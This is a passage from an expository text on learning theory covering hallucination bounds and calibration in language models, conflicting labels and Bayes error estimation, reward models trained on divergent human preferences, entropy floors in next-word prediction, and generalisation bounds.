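The allowance for chance is much smaller here, at 0.007 for a million examples. But each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes the third term 0.82 and the bound uninformative. The bound is more useful for statements with vastly more false versions than true ones, such as who ate what, when, where and why.

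Neither theorem covers all the false statements that language models make. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to published articles tend to appear many times in the training data, so their theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent them. Rules can settle other questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, even for numbers the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues give an example of an error caused by a poor method rather than missing data, in which DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" but a related model that spelled out the word first got it right.

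### Calibration and abstention

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues needs a weaker condition. The miscalibration δ is the difference between how often the model produces any of the responses to which it gives a probability above 1/E and how often any of those responses occurs in real text.

To see why this term is necessary in the theorem, suppose that real text always contains an answer to the question and that unseen people have a total probability of 0.20. A model answers correctly for everyone it has seen and guesses uniformly among 365 dates for everyone else. Each guess has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the set contains only the correct answers for seen people. These make up 80% of both the model's responses and real text, so δ is 0. The model's error rate is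 just under 0.20.

A second model says "I don't know" for everyone it has not seen, and makes no errors. It gives this response a probability of 1, far above the threshold, so all of its responses fall in the set. Only 80% of real text falls in the set, because "I don't know" never appears in real text in this example. The difference, δ, is therefore 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate, so the theorem no longer requires any errors.

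The second model therefore describes the text less accurately, although most users would prefer it. This matters because language models are first pretrained to predict text by minimising logarithmic loss. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the set by the same factor, and rescaling the rest to match, would lower that loss. Training flexible enough to make this adjustment should leave δ small. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later reinforcement learning.

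The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. They blame the persistence of the problem largely on scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains. They propose telling the model the penalty for errors in advance. For example, a right answer could earn one point, a wrong one lose nine and "I don't know" score zero, so that answering would raise the expected score only if the model was more than 90% confident.

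Withholding doubtful answers also removes correct ones when a model's confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means discarding 52% of the correct ones. This happens despite good calibration because many right and wrong answers have similar confidence. A model with the same error rate that gave every answer a confidence of 75% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence could not be used to choose which answers to withhold.

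Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They work in Kalai and Vempala's framework, without prompts or abstention, and define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data are all true. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates will also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

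If true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, then a model has no way to favour the true ones, and nearly all of its new statements are false. More training data does not change this as long as the model still makes new statements. By contrast, one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the dataset grows, which left open the possibility that enough data could remove the problem. However, the framework defines a fact narrowly, as any statement that the source of the training data could produce, so a true sentence that could never appear in that source counts as a hallucination.

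### Experiments with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the monofact rate, miscalibration and hallucination are related. Their first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns repeated each record a random number of times, using a heavy-tailed distribution with an adjustable shape, and trained each model on 10,000 draws. As they varied the shape to raise the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

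The hallucination rate rises with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts, but the slope is about half of what a perfectly calibrated model would show. Under Kalai and Vempala's bound, a hallucination rate of 50% at a monofact rate of 100% requires miscalibration of about 0.5 or more. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. They treat the bound as a qualitative guide because the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data.

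They then changed the calibration without changing the monofact rate, by giving extra weight to a random part of the training data. In some of the bigram experiments, adding weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. Adding weight to all of them had no effect, because the extra counts cancel out.

The second set of experiments fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. The monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower. For T5-small at a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have continued to improve it slightly.

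The timing of the repetition mattered in a way the theory does not predict. Late repetition reduced hallucination in the two T5 models but increased it in the two GPT-2 models, where early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any model. This is good evidence that calibration can be traded against hallucination in a controlled setting, but it only weakly supports any particular way of doing so. The models were small and old even in 2025, and the biographies were synthetic. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

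*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also considers models with limited memory. Random facts have no reusable structure, so a model can tell them from falsehoods only by remembering which statements were true. If the model can store only a limited amount of information per fact but still recognises a fixed share of the facts, its rate of accepting falsehoods cannot fall to zero as true statements become ever rarer among plausible ones. A model with too little memory can therefore make errors even about facts in its training data, and the missing mass does not count these errors.

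### Whether unseen statements are equally likely to be true

Kalai and Vempala assume that, once the training data are known, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute this for science. Under this assumption, any new statement a model made would almost certainly be false, but chemists know that some untested compounds are much more plausible than others.

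They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the frontier statements that a model produces must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per falsehood on average. A higher monofact rate indicates a larger missing mass, which allows more discoveries and more falsehoods.

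To test this, they fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1. One task was to name a material, given its constituent elements and some of its properties. The test materials first appeared in a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The other was to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would give it a specified activity. In both tasks and for both models, exact matches with the recorded answer rose steadily with the monofact rate. Falsehoods also rose on held-out materials from the same period as the training data.

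Calibration again made a difference. With one pass through the second-stage training data, discoveries increased with the monofact rate, while calibration error stayed nearly the same. With three or five passes, calibration error increased with the monofact rate and discoveries did not.

Their objection to the assumption seems right for chemistry, but it does not affect birthdays, which are reasonably described as uniform random choices. The experiments are harder to interpret as a test of the missing-mass theory, because a "monofact" in the materials task is a combination of elements that occurs once, not a statement that occurs once. The same combination can form different compounds, as hydrogen and oxygen form both water and hydrogen peroxide. A higher monofact rate could therefore just mean that the model was trained on a wider range of chemistry.

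Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this by fixing the number of combinations at 5,000 in training sets of 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate. But with both numbers fixed, raising the rate also raises the average number of examples per remaining combination. Every combination has two examples at a rate of 0, while 4,000 combinations have one each and the other 1,000 have six each at a rate of 0.4. The gain might come from the combinations with six examples instead of those that occur once, and this design cannot separate the two explanations.

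## Repeated inputs with conflicting labels

The missing mass concerns inputs that have no label in the sample. Inputs with several different labels are a separate problem, because any function the learner picks will incur some loss on them. This unavoidable loss depends on the loss function, and estimates of it from the sample tend to be too low.

### The best output under each loss

Suppose an input occurs several times in the sample and a fraction q of its labels are 1. Predicting 1 gives an average 0-1 loss of 1 − q on those copies, and predicting 0 gives q. Predicting the majority label therefore minimises the loss, which is then the smaller of q and 1 − q.

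Under squared loss, the output v can be any number, and its average loss splits into two parts:

average squared loss = (v − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (v − q)² depends on the output, and it is zero when v = q. The best output is therefore the mean of the labels, and the remaining loss is their variance.

Logarithmic loss splits in a similar way. If the function gives label 1 a probability of v, then

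average logarithmic loss = H(q) + KL(q, v).

H(q) is the entropy of the labels, −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). KL(q, v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q log(q/v) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − v)), which is never negative and is zero only when v = q. The best outputs are therefore the label frequencies. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, which is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the earlier examples.

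If a learner can set the output for each input separately, the lowest empirical loss is the average of these remainders, weighted by each input's share of the sample. Replacing the sample shares and label frequencies with the true probabilities gives the lowest population loss. In the running example, only input a has conflicting labels. Its four labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so q is 0.75, which happens to equal the true probability of label 1.

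| Loss | Best output on a | Remaining loss on a | Sample floor (× 4/8) | Population floor (× 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Squared | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.075 |
| Logarithmic, in bits | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.406 | 0.325 |

The Bayes error is the lowest expected 0-1 loss that any classifier can achieve on the population. For any number of classes, it equals one minus the probability of the most likely class, averaged over inputs (Zhang and Sun, 2024, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*). A learner with a limited hypothesis class may be unable to reach this minimum, and it generally needs more examples when labels conflict.

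### Why the sample floor is too low on average

The sample floor is above the population floor in this example only because the sample contains more copies of *a* than average. The sample floor is usually below the population floor, because the learner chooses the majority label from the same labels it is scored on.

If a sample contains two copies of an input, each independently labelled 1 with probability 0.75, their labels disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Any prediction is then wrong on one of the two copies. If the labels agree, predicting the shared label fits both. The lowest achievable error rate on the two copies therefore averages 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875, although no function can have a true error rate below 0.25 on this input. The table extends the calculation.

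| Copies of the input | Expected floor, 0-1 loss | Squared loss | Logarithmic loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.141 | 0.591 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.731 |
| True floor | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.811 |

For squared loss, the expected floor with m copies is the true variance times (m − 1)/m. This is why statisticians divide by m − 1 instead of m when they estimate a variance.

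The function that fits the sample best also has a higher error rate on new examples than the lowest attainable rate, which is 0.25 here. With three copies of the input, the majority label is 0 in about 16% of samples, so a rule that copies the majority has an average true error rate of 0.33. Its average measured error on the three labels is 0.19.

Over all samples of eight from the five-input distribution, the sample floor for 0-1 loss averages 0.082, compared with a Bayes error of 0.10. In about 47% of these samples, no input has conflicting labels, so the sample floor is zero. A sample without conflicts therefore doesn't show that labels are certain. The Abalone dataset has no repeated inputs, so its sample floor would be zero even if its labels were random.

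Under logarithmic loss, this mistake can make the population risk infinite. If a occurs four times in the sample, all four labels are 1 with probability 0.32. The function with the lowest empirical loss then assigns label 1 a probability of 1 for a. Its loss is zero on those four examples but infinite on the quarter of new cases of a that have label 0.

### Estimating the Bayes error from several labels per input

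Researchers want to know the Bayes error because it shows how much improvement is possible on a task. It can also reveal a faulty measurement, since no classifier's true error rate can be lower.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a direct estimate for tasks with two classes. Suppose someone knows the exact chance pᵢ of label 1 for each of n inputs. The estimate is

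(1/n) × the sum of min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) over the n inputs.

This estimate is correct on average, and with 10,000 inputs it is within 0.007 of the Bayes error with 95% probability. It requires neither a trained model nor the inputs themselves. For example, a hospital could supply its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis without releasing any patient records.

In practice nobody knows the exact probability that an input has label 1, so researchers ask m people to label each input and use the share who chose label 1. This brings back the bias in the table above, and with a single label per input the error estimate is always zero. Ishida and colleagues proved that the bias disappears as m grows, but their bound on it is very loose for realistic numbers of labels.

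Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved a tighter one. The estimate is never too high on average. For an input with chance p of label 1, the average shortfall is at most the smaller of

p(1 − p) / (m × |2p − 1|) and √(π/(2m)).

For p = 0.75, the left-hand expression is 0.375/m, which is 0.094 with four labels and 0.0075 with fifty. The actual shortfall with four labels is 0.027. Evenly split inputs are harder because chance mostly determines which label has the majority. For p = 0.5, the shortfall with fifty labels is still about 0.056.

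Ushio and colleagues applied their result to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, which they regrouped into animals and everything else. The test set has 10,000 pictures, and a companion dataset called CIFAR-10H provides about 50 human labels for each. The new guarantee limits the bias to 0.00276. By their calculation, the older guarantee allowed a bias of up to 0.557, while the formula as Ishida and colleagues print it gives about 0.415. Both older figures are too large to be useful for a quantity that cannot exceed 0.5.

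To get this figure, they assumed that the Bayes error, the lowest possible error, is at most 0.0005, which is the test error of a Vision Transformer, a neural network for images. Very few pictures can then have evenly split labels. The less likely label can have a probability above 0.067 for at most 0.75% of the pictures. Together, these pictures add at most about 0.0013 to the shortfall, and the rest add at most about 0.0014.

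The improvement is real but smaller than this example suggests. The estimate is an average of non-negative numbers, so it cannot be negative. It can therefore fall below the Bayes error by at most the Bayes error itself, which the same assumption already limits to 0.0005. The theorem is more useful for harder tasks. With fifty labels per input and a Bayes error of at most 0.10, it limits the bias to about 0.066.

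Both guarantees also assume that the labels come from the distribution whose Bayes error is being estimated, but the CIFAR-10H labels do not. Ishida and colleagues found that the Vision Transformer's test error was below the estimated Bayes error for all four ways they grouped the classes, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set, but its error on a newly collected test set was also below the estimate.

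The explanation is that the two sets of labels were collected differently. The creators of CIFAR-10 searched the web for class names, shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people to remove the mislabelled pictures. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes, so their answers varied more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from those answers, its error rose to about the estimated floor or slightly above it. The Bayes error therefore depends on the labelling procedure, even when the pictures are the same.

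Ushio and colleagues propose a correction called isotonic calibration, which needs one label per input from the original procedure. It sorts the inputs by the share of people who chose label 1, then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the original labels in squared error. Suppose four pictures have shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and original labels of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The closest sequence is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.25.

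The estimate provably approaches the Bayes error as the number of inputs grows, provided the shares put the inputs in the right order. On CIFAR-10, the correction gave a far more plausible figure. The assumption about order could still fail, since shrinking a picture may hide a small animal but leave a large one recognisable.

Calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. In the running example, 60% of all labels are 1, so predicting label 1 with probability 0.6 for every input is perfectly calibrated. The resulting estimate of the Bayes error is 0.40, four times the true value, because a constant prediction ignores the differences between inputs.

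Ishida and colleagues also estimated the Bayes error of decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and obtained error rates between 6.8% and 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. These are estimates of the lowest error rate achievable from the average score alone, so someone who had also read the reviews might predict the decisions better.

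### Where conflicts come from

The Bayes error at *a* doesn't depend on why its labels vary, but the right response does. The simplest cause is a recording error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of a person who, tired or distracted, marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. If a quarter of the labels on *a* are such slips, a function that predicts 1 on *a* makes no real errors there. Collecting more labels and taking the majority solves the problem, as long as slips are independent and less common than correct answers.

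Collecting more labels does not resolve an ambiguous input. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The photograph does not contain enough information to settle the question, so asking a thousand people would only measure the uncertainty more precisely. Chew and colleagues give a verbal example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks.

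Sometimes labels conflict because the input omits a variable that determines the label. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Learning for Open-Ended Data*, consider a picture of a red sphere that some web pages label "red" and others "sphere". A single model trained on both labels gives each a probability of one half. They define the mapping rank of a dataset as the smallest number of functions that together account for every example. The rank is 1 if no input has conflicting labels. It is 2 for the running sample, since one function can output 1 on a and another can output 0. Adding the missing variable to the input, which for the sphere is whether the label describes colour or shape, makes the label a function of the input again.

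The extra variable also makes unseen inputs more likely. Suppose input a covers two situations, daylight with probability 0.3 and label 1, and darkness with probability 0.1 and label 0. Recording the light reduces the Bayes error from 0.10 to zero. But the domain now has six inputs instead of five, and the expected missing mass for a sample of eight rises from 0.16 to 0.21. Adding every variable that might matter would eventually make every input unique, leaving no repeated inputs or conflicting labels with which to detect uncertainty.

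Annotators may also differ consistently. In another example from Chew and colleagues, one person always marks a correct claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true and another always marks it as false, because only one of them has medical knowledge. The majority could easily be wrong about such a claim. For hate speech or sentiment there may be no single correct label, and Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model in which each annotator has their own true label.

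Their basic model treats a recorded label as the true label plus three errors, which come from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary circumstances. Some sets of labels can't separate these errors. For example, if four people label the same item 1, 1, 1 and 0, the labels fit a slip by the fourth person as well as they fit a settled difference of opinion. Asking the same people again, or seeing how each of them labels other items, would help to distinguish the two.

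More information does not always reduce disagreement between annotators. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 statements. Five people judged whether each statement followed from a photograph's caption, contradicted it or did neither, and then judged the statement against the photograph itself. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average change was not clearly different from zero. On statements that split the group, people's average confidence was still between 4.6 and 4.8 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

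This result is consistent with the arithmetic of missing variables. Adding a variable to an input cannot raise the average floor, but the experiment replaced the caption with a photograph instead of adding one to it, and a photograph contains many details that people can interpret differently. The experiment shows that a richer input does not always lead people to agree. The high confidence on split items suggests that many of the conflicting labels were not guesses.

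### Reward models trained on conflicting preferences

Developers of chatbots often train them on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

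Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

In preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the preferred response, so labels conflict whenever people disagree about the same pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was.

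One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, or use the space for something else. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of benefit from the mention, while the other 20% gain ten. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model with the lowest logarithmic loss scores the mention 1.39 below the alternative. Its loss is 0.72 bits, the minimum possible for any function of the same input, yet a chatbot trained to maximise its score would withhold the information.

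If low-income users instead gain only half a unit, the average benefit becomes −0.7, so leaving the grant out is better, but every comparison comes out as before. No learning algorithm could distinguish the two cases from comparisons alone, however many it had. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If users instead rated the responses in units of benefit, minimising squared loss would recover the average, since the best output under squared loss is the mean.

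They also show that, given unlimited data with pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward model's Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count instead of the average. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the others. This ranking can differ from majority preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses x, y, z and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. A majority prefers x to y. But x wins 60% of its comparisons and y wins 70%, because everyone prefers y to z, so the reward model puts y first. Removing z, which nobody ranks first, would put x first.

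Even when people disagree, the ranking generally matches the average benefit if the variation around that average has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. Momentary slips may well meet these conditions, but disagreement about the grant does not, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using a public dataset in which annotators labelled half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain harmful responses, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

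| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a different kind of reward model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. It shows the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, and the rest reflects hidden context. This share was much lower when the two sets of labels were mixed, although the models received no information about which instruction the annotators had followed. Scoring responses by a very low percentile of the predicted range penalises those that people disagree about. In one version of the model, this reduced the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy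 on helpfulness.

Conflicting labels are also common in ordinary preference data, where the conflict is less clear than when two sets of instructions are mixed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% and 24% of pairs, not counting pairs on which every preference was slight. The paper sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, while errors in the responses accounted for 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreements therefore reflected taste or an unclear request, and taking the majority label treats them as mistakes.

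With enough data, a flexible model trained on every individual label should learn the label frequencies and predict close to 50% on evenly split pairs. But in one set of experiments, training on all the labels made the reward model less decisive even where annotators agreed, with its average predicted preference falling from 0.79 to 0.67 in one dataset. It still predicted nearly as strong a preference on split pairs as on agreed ones. These pairs were new, so the model had to infer from the text alone how divided people would be, which is harder than reproducing the frequencies for a pair it has seen.

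Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons cannot fix the scale of a predicted mean and variance, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They add two labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people put a response above 0 and 50% above 1, a normal distribution must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

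The method improved results on four datasets, but it relies on the normal distribution. In the grant example, 20% of people put the mention above both thresholds whether they gain two units or ten, so the two labels cannot distinguish a gain of two from a gain of ten. Fang and colleagues also took their threshold labels from other reward models and language-model judges, which may not reflect the full range of human opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, still lists as an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to identify what people want.

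### The entropy floor in next-word prediction

A language model's input is the text so far, and its label is the next token, a word or part of a word. Many continuations are possible after most passages, so even a perfect model has a positive logarithmic loss. The formula for a single input carries over when averaged over contexts:

loss = conditional entropy of the next token + average KL divergence from the true probabilities.

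Better models can reduce the divergence but not the entropy. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) call the divergence reducible loss and the entropy irreducible loss in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*.

Counting repeated contexts in a collection of text does not reveal the floor. Short phrases recur with different continuations, but a passage of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so its sample floor is zero. Researchers instead have to measure how well models predict new text. No predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy, so any model's loss on new text is an upper limit for the floor.

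Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a text and concluded that the entropy per character levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise with four language models and much longer contexts. On web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters. On poetry, the loss was higher and seemed to level off.

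The earlier text therefore acts like a missing variable. A sentence from the middle of a report has many possible continuations when read alone, and fewer when the reader has the preceding pages. So the entropy floor for English depends on the kind of text and the length of the context. Scheibner and colleagues think the floor for web text could eventually fall to zero as the context grows, though very slowly.

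Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a floor on the loss by extrapolation. They measured the loss of many models on web text from August 2026 and fitted curves of the form E + A/N^η, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model. They estimated E at about 0.46 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English), with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.48. The upper limit of that range is the lowest loss they measured. The estimate is much less secure than the upper limit because it depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the largest model in the data.

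A well-calibrated model has not necessarily reached the floor, for the same reason that good calibration did not guarantee a good estimate of the Bayes error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. It is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is far above the floor.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). If an older and a newer model see the same context, the older one's loss must have been above the floor by at least the difference between their losses. The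 older models therefore had more room for improvement than their slow progress suggested, but the figures do not show how much is left.

A model's loss can fall below the entropy on training text, unlike on new text, because the model can memorise which of several possible continuations occurred. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) estimated the entropy of individual tokens in their training data and trained models to bring the loss on each token close to its estimated entropy, but not below it. These models predicted new text better than models trained in the usual way, to minimise the training loss.

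## Bounding the gap when the function comes from a limited class

A learner that memorises the labels in its sample can reduce its empirical risk below any loss it could achieve on new examples. The size of this difference depends on how many functions it could have chosen. With a single candidate, a standard inequality gives a small bound on the generalisation gap, and we can use learning theory to calculate how much this guarantee weakens as candidates are added.

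### A function fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes down a function f before collecting any data, then measures its error on n independent examples. Each example is an error with probability R(f), so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average strays from its expected value. For any ε above zero,

Pr( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

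Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% margin of √(ln(40)/(2n)). The margin is about 0.014 for 10,000 examples and 0.48 for eight. With eight examples, a measured error of 0.125 would be compatible with a true error of about 0.6.

The inequality does not depend on the size of the domain. The margin is 0.014 whether the domain has five inputs or a trillion, even if nearly every future input is missing from the sample. A function fixed before the sample is drawn can't have been fitted to it, so its error on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its error on future inputs.

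Because the inequality must hold for every possible error rate, it is often pessimistic. Slides from Columbia University compare it with the usual normal approximation, whose margin shrinks with √(R(1 − R)). A function with a true error R of 0.10 has a measured error within 0.006 of that in about 95% of samples of 10,000. The inequality also requires a loss with fixed limits. If the loss always lies between a and b, the margin is multiplied by b − a. Logarithmic loss can be infinite, so the inequality gives no guarantee for it.

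### Why the margin fails for a learned function

The earlier domain of 40 yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion equally likely inputs. Suppose that half of them have label 1, in no particular pattern. A learner stores 10,000 labelled examples in a lookup table and outputs 0 for any input not in the table. Its empirical risk is zero, but it errs on about half of all new inputs, so its generalisation gap is about 0.5, more than 30 times the margin above.

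Hoeffding's inequality still holds for any individual table fixed before the sample is drawn. If the learner's table were tested on 10,000 new examples, its measured error would almost certainly be close to 0.5. A table fixed in advance with a true error of 0.5 would have no errors on only about one sample in 2^10,000. The inequality doesn't apply to the learner's table on the sample used to build it, because the learner builds a different table for each sample and always fits that sample perfectly.

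### Adding up failure probabilities

The remedy is to require the sample to be accurate for every function the learner might choose. Call the set of candidates H and their number |H|. For each candidate, the probability that its measured error is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

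Pr( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε for some f in H ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²).

If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, the margin is now √(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n)). A class of 2²⁰ functions, about a million, could contain all the rules that someone could specify by answering 20 yes-or-no questions. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin for this class is about 0.030. That is roughly double the margin for a single function, because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|.

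| Functions in the class | 95% margin with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.030 |
| 2¹²⁸ | 0.068 |
| 2^1,000 | 0.187 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.589 |

The last margin is useless, since guessing by coin toss has an error rate of 0.5. The lookup-table learner chooses from a far larger class still, because it can produce a huge number of different tables from different samples.

The count must include every function the learner could have returned, including those it rejected. If an analyst tries 16 different classes of 2²⁰ functions each and reports the best result, the analyst has chosen from up to 2²⁴ functions, and the margin is 0.032. That is a small increase over the margin for one class, but it is valid only if the analyst listed the 16 classes before looking at the data.

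When the measured errors of all the functions in a class are close to their true errors at the same time, theorists speak of uniform convergence. It makes empirical risk minimisation safe. Let f̂ be the function with the lowest empirical risk and f* the one with the lowest population risk. If every function is within ε, then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no function in the class has a lower empirical risk than f̂. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, the true risk of f̂ is therefore at most 0.06 above that of the best function in the class.

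Even the best function in the class may be poor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call its risk the approximation error, and the learner's additional risk the estimation error. In the running example, a class containing only the two constant functions has an approximation error of 0.40, the risk of always predicting 1. The class of all 32 functions on the five inputs lowers this to the Bayes error of 0.10. With 1,000 examples, its margin is 0.060, compared with 0.047 for the smaller class, so the larger class is clearly the better choice. On the trillion-input domain, the class of all functions also reaches the Bayes error, but with 1,000 examples its margin is too large to guarantee anything about the learned function's risk.

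### Infinite classes and VC dimension

A threshold function on a line outputs 1 for every number above a cut-off t and 0 for the rest, like a rule that flags blood pressure above some limit. There are infinitely many cut-offs, so adding up a failure probability for each one gives infinity. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first suggest counting only the thresholds a computer can represent. If it stores the cut-off in 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴, which gives a margin of 0.049 with 10,000 examples. But this margin depends on how the machine stores numbers, and it doesn't explain why thresholds are easy to learn.

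A better approach is to count the labellings that the class can produce on a sample. When n different numbers are arranged from smallest to largest, the cut-off can fall below all of them, above all of them or between two neighbours, so thresholds can produce n + 1 labellings. For 10,000 different numbers, thresholds can produce only 10,001 of the 2^10,000 conceivable labellings.

Two cut-offs between the same neighbours have the same empirical risk, but their population risks may differ, so it is not enough to count labellings of the sample itself. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of the same size. If a function's population risk is far from its error on the real sample, then its errors on the two samples will probably be far apart as well. That comparison involves only 2n inputs, on which the class has a limited number of labellings, and the union bound applies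 to those. Their inequality is

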